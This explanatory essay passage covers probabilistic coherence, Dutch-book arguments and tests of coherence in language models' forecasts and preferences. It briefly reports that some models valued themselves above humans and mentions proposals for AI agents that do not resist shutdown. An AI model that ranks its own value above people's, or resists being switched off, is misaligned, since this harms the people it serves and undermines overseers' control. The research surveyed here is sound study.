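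The guarantee doesn't apply to every way of becoming more coherent. If the agent moved to 0.1 for rain and 0.9 for no rain, it would be perfectly coherent, but its score on a rainy day would rise from 0.41 to 1.62. The guarantee also applies only to the total score, not to each price. If the agent lowers its price for rain from 0.6 to 0.55 and it rains, the new price is less accurate than the old one.

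Even the guaranteed path can lead to worse decisions. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* discusses an agent that knows a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. It gives heads a probability of 0.2 but carelessly gives tails 0.2 as well. The closest coherent probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and adopting them removes the sure loss and lowers the score from 0.68 to 0.5 however the coin lands. Suppose the agent then has to choose between a gamble that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and a second that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. By the known chances, the first is worth 3.8 and the second 4.6. With its old probability for heads, the agent would have chosen the second. With a probability of 0.5, the gambles seem to be worth 3.5 and 2.5, so it chooses the first.

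The agent should instead have kept 0.2 for heads and raised tails to 0.8. Its score would be 1.28 if the coin landed heads, so this improvement isn't guaranteed, but its expected score is only 0.32. Konek concludes that exploitability is a poor measure of how well beliefs guide action, since a conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster can both be perfectly coherent. Konek would keep Staffel's general strategy but replace exploitability with a direct measure of how good the resulting decisions are. If that measure is similar enough to the measure of accuracy, some path towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both accuracy and decisions.

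Babic raises a different problem, about comparing agents over time. Suppose agents A and B have incoherent beliefs about a coin's bias, and A is less incoherent than B. They toss the coin once and update by Bayes' rule, without rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. If the coin lands heads, A remains less incoherent, but if it lands tails, B becomes less incoherent than A. Both update in the same way, so the comparison depends on luck. Rescaling would avoid this, but only by removing the incoherence being compared. It also isn't obvious how incoherent agents should update, because standard conditionalization isn't defined for them. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, extend the betting argument for conditionalization to find a property that good updating plans should have even when an agent starts out incoherent.

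### Three tests for AI systems

Incoherence is easier to measure in a language model than in a person, because the model can answer thousands of related questions cheaply. The economist Isaiah Andrews proposes to take advantage of this in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which turns three theorems into tests that use only the model's responses to invented problems. The tests need no correct answers or human ratings, and each one also produces a penalty that developers could use in training. The paper doesn't run the tests on a model.

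| Theorem | What the model provides | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| De Finetti | probabilities for related events | no probability function fits its answers |
| Afriat | purchases at various prices and budgets | no utility function over bundles of goods fits its choices |
| Echenique and Saito | investments that pay out in different circumstances | no single set of beliefs and cautious utility function for money fits its choices |

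In de Finetti's test, the tester starts with a list of mutually exclusive possibilities and builds events from them, such as "rain in Boston but not in New York". The tester therefore knows in advance how the events are logically related. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, then finds the largest profit that a bookie can guarantee with bets whose sizes add up to 1. For the rain tickets this is 0.05, matching the 5 percent in the first table. The computing time grows with the number of possibilities, and twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions already produce more than a million.

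A 1967 theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat applies to purchases. Suppose apples cost 1 euro and loaves 2 euros, and an agent spends 10 euros on two apples and four loaves. The next day the prices are reversed, and it spends 10 euros on four apples and two loaves. On each day it could have bought the other day's bundle for 8 euros, so the first purchase suggests that it prefers the first bundle, and the second suggests the opposite. The theorem states that a utility function that always favours having more can explain a set of purchases if and only if they contain no cycle of this kind, however long.

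The size of the violation is how far the budgets used in the comparisons must shrink before the cycle disappears. Here they must shrink to 80 percent of their original size, so the penalty is 0.2. This index can miss a violation if two bundles cost exactly the same, but Andrews proves that drawing prices at random avoids the problem.

The third test, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, looks at beliefs and preferences together. Suppose one contract pays 1 euro if it rains on Saturday and another pays 1 euro if it doesn't. The first costs 0.60 euros and the second 0.40, and an agent with 10 euros buys 12 rain contracts and 7 dry ones. A cautious investor, for whom each extra euro is worth no more than the last, would buy more of the more expensive contract only if it thought the chance of rain was at least 0.6. The prices then swap, and the agent, now with 100 euros, buys 70 rain contracts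 and 120 dry ones. By the same reasoning, a cautious agent would do this only if it thought the chance of rain was at most 0.4.

If the agent learned nothing between the two purchases, no single belief explains both. De Finetti's test can't detect this because the agent never states a probability. Afriat's test can't either, because the second bundle would have cost 90 euros at the first day's prices, far more than the agent had. Andrews found no studies that had applied this test to language models.

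If a model passes one of these tests, no other test of the same answers could show a violation of the same standard. But a model with absurd beliefs or terrible goals can still pass. For example, it can get a perfect score on de Finetti's test by giving every listed possibility the same probability, without knowing anything about the weather. Andrews therefore presents the penalties as an addition to other training and evaluation methods.

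The standard may also be too strict. The third test fails a model for preferring known risks to unknown ones, which could be sensible caution. Afriat's test has a similar problem with agents that have preferential gaps, like the person who can't choose between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Such an agent may choose arbitrarily, and its choices may then form a cycle. Training it to reduce the penalty would push it to close the gap, but Thornley's proposal for AI agents that don't resist being switched off relies on keeping certain gaps open.

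All three tests assume that the answers come from a single agent. A language model can play many characters, and a cautious pensioner and a reckless gambler need not agree. Andrews suggests giving the model one role for each batch of questions. In 2025 Wen found that asking a model to act as a particular kind of expert, such as an economist, made its choices substantially less consistent. In 2023 Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgeting tasks about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average score on Afriat's index was above 0.997 out of 1, better than people in similar experiments, but the tasks had only two goods and fairly few budgets, so violations had less chance to appear.

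### Checking forecasts before the event

De Finetti's approach is useful in forecasting, where the correct answer may not be known for years. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked language models for the probabilities of logically related events and measured how inconsistent the answers were.

They used ten checks. In the simplest, the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1. In another, the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A must equal the probability that both happen. The base questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and from news articles, and all concerned events after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, wrote the related questions, and a second query to a language model filtered out those that didn't have the intended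 logical form. Each forecaster received 500 sets of questions per check, except OpenAI's o1-preview, which received only 50 because of its cost. Each question was answered separately. The other forecasters were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1.

Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit an opponent can guarantee in a market. An opponent who moves a price from p to q earns log q − log p if the event happens and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. In the rain example, moving the prices from 0.6 and 0.5 to about 0.55 and 0.45 earns the opponent 0.01 whether or not it rains. The study counts any guaranteed profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check, so these prices barely fail.

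This measure is stricter about probabilities near 0 and 1. If a forecaster gives an event 0.89 and its negation 0.01, the total is off by 0.1, as with the rain tickets. Dividing the loss by the number of tickets gives 5 percent in both cases, but the guaranteed profit in this market is about 0.057, more than five times what it is for the rain tickets. That makes sense for forecasting, where the difference between 1 and 11 percent can matter far more than the difference between 50 and 60 percent.

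Among the forecasters that did better than random guessing, the more consistent ones also tended to be more accurate. For some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, the correlation with accuracy was above 0.9, while others gave little information. The checks may help compare forecasters before anyone knows the answers. The researchers published 3,000 checks about events up to 2028. But the correlation doesn't show that consistency makes a forecaster accurate, because a more capable model may be better at both.

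The researchers tested this by building a forecaster that corrects its own inconsistencies. It generates related questions, finds any guaranteed profit its answers allow, and adjusts them to remove it. The corrections made the forecaster more consistent on the checks it was designed for but not on others, and they didn't make its forecasts more accurate. The result is compatible with De Bona and Staffel's theorem, which guarantees an improvement only in the total score for all the related questions. The answer to the original question can get worse, as the price for rain does on a rainy day. The total gain may be small, like the 0.005 in the rain example.

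Training for accuracy seems to work better. Andrews writes that Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model in 2025 for forecasting real outcomes, and that its inconsistencies on the same benchmark decreased even though nobody had trained it to be consistent. One would expect this if coherence comes partly from knowing how things are related. A forecaster who understands an election will give the candidates chances that add up to 1, but a forecaster can also make the chances add up without learning anything about the election.

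Paleka and colleagues studied only models from 2024, and newer ones are much more capable, but models are still incoherent in the more recent work that Andrews surveys. In 2026 Kim and colleagues found that language models violated a martingale property, so their predictions drifted in ways a coherent forecaster's wouldn't. Qiu and colleagues found that models failed to apply Bayes' rule correctly. Training reduced both problems, and for Bayes' rule the improvement carried over to new tasks.

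### Utilities fitted to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined how coherent language models' preferences are. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these to 23 models (18 open-source and 5 proprietary) and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, requiring an answer of "A" or "B". There are 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers used a method that selects the most informative ones.

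Because a model may answer differently when the same question is repeated, they recorded how often it chose each outcome. They then fitted a statistical model in which the utility of every outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcome x has average utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the language model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

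The fitted utilities matched the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had firmer preferences and fewer cycles. If a model chose by tossing coins, its preferences among three random outcomes would form a cycle a quarter of the time. The largest models' preferences did so less than 1 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models in a meaningful sense. They also report troubling preferences, including cases where a model valued itself above humans. Other researchers have since built on the method, for example to study models' preferences about education in *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026).

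Language models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. This balances out the effect of order, but it also hides how large that effect is. A model that always answers "A" would choose each outcome half the time, and the analysis would treat it as indifferent between them. An even split could therefore mean indifference, a preferential gap or a habit of choosing the first option. Thornley's test could distinguish the first two, because a small improvement to one outcome would change an indifferent agent's split.

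Andrews also notes that rewording a choice, or reordering the words, may change a model's answer. He therefore recommends asking each question in several forms and counting any inconsistency against the model. By his account, Ajayi and colleagues stress-tested the fitted preferences in 2026 and found that substantial incoherence remained. He considers it unsettled how strongly coherent values emerge in larger models.

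Rewording also matters for interpreting a good fit. A program that always chose the longer of two descriptions would have complete preferences with no cycles, and the order of the descriptions wouldn't affect its choices. A utility function would fit those choices perfectly, although the program only counts letters. Rewording the descriptions would reveal this, because the program's preferences would change with their length. The largest language models are surely doing something more sophisticated, but the absence of cycles doesn't show what they are doing. A good fit supports only the claim that a model chooses as if it had these utilities.

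Showing that a model has an internal utility function requires looking inside it. Mazeika and colleagues report that language models form internal representations of utility. But finding a pattern of activity that matches the fitted numbers would not show that the model uses that pattern to choose. A stronger test would be to alter the pattern and see whether the model's choices change as predicted.

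The fitted numbers are also closer to Jeffrey's desirabilities than to utilities of worlds, which are the kind of utility Demski objects to. "You receive a pet parrot" is an event, true in many worlds that differ in whether the parrot talks, how long it lives and much else. A successful fit to 500 such events is therefore no evidence that a model has a utility function on worlds.

### Beliefs and choices together

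Coherent forecasts don't guarantee coherent preferences, and a model could have both but fail to combine them. The 2026 studies Andrews describes find problems of both kinds. Tak and colleagues tested language models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and found widespread violations, though models that reasoned longer before answering did substantially better. Yamin and colleagues asked models for probabilities in decision tasks and compared these with the models' choices. The stated probabilities didn't fully explain the choices, which suggests the models weren't acting only on the beliefs they reported.

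This matters to anyone who hopes to predict an AI system's behavior from its forecasts. A model might forecast a 10 percent chance that a plan will fail, then act as if the chance were 40 percent. Its forecasts could still pass all of Paleka and colleagues' checks, because those checks don't cover its actions.

Echenique and Saito's test would detect some of these mismatches, but only in choices about money. For outcomes such as the parrot, one could test Jeffrey's averaging formula directly. Suppose a model values a parrot that talks at 10 and one that doesn't at 2, and thinks a parrot it received would have a 0.25 chance of talking. It should then value receiving a parrot at 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. If it values receiving one at 7, its beliefs and values don't fit together, even if its forecasts are coherent and its preferences contain no cycles. This test needs values on a common scale,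 which a ranking alone doesn't provide, but one could obtain them by offering the model lotteries with stated chances.
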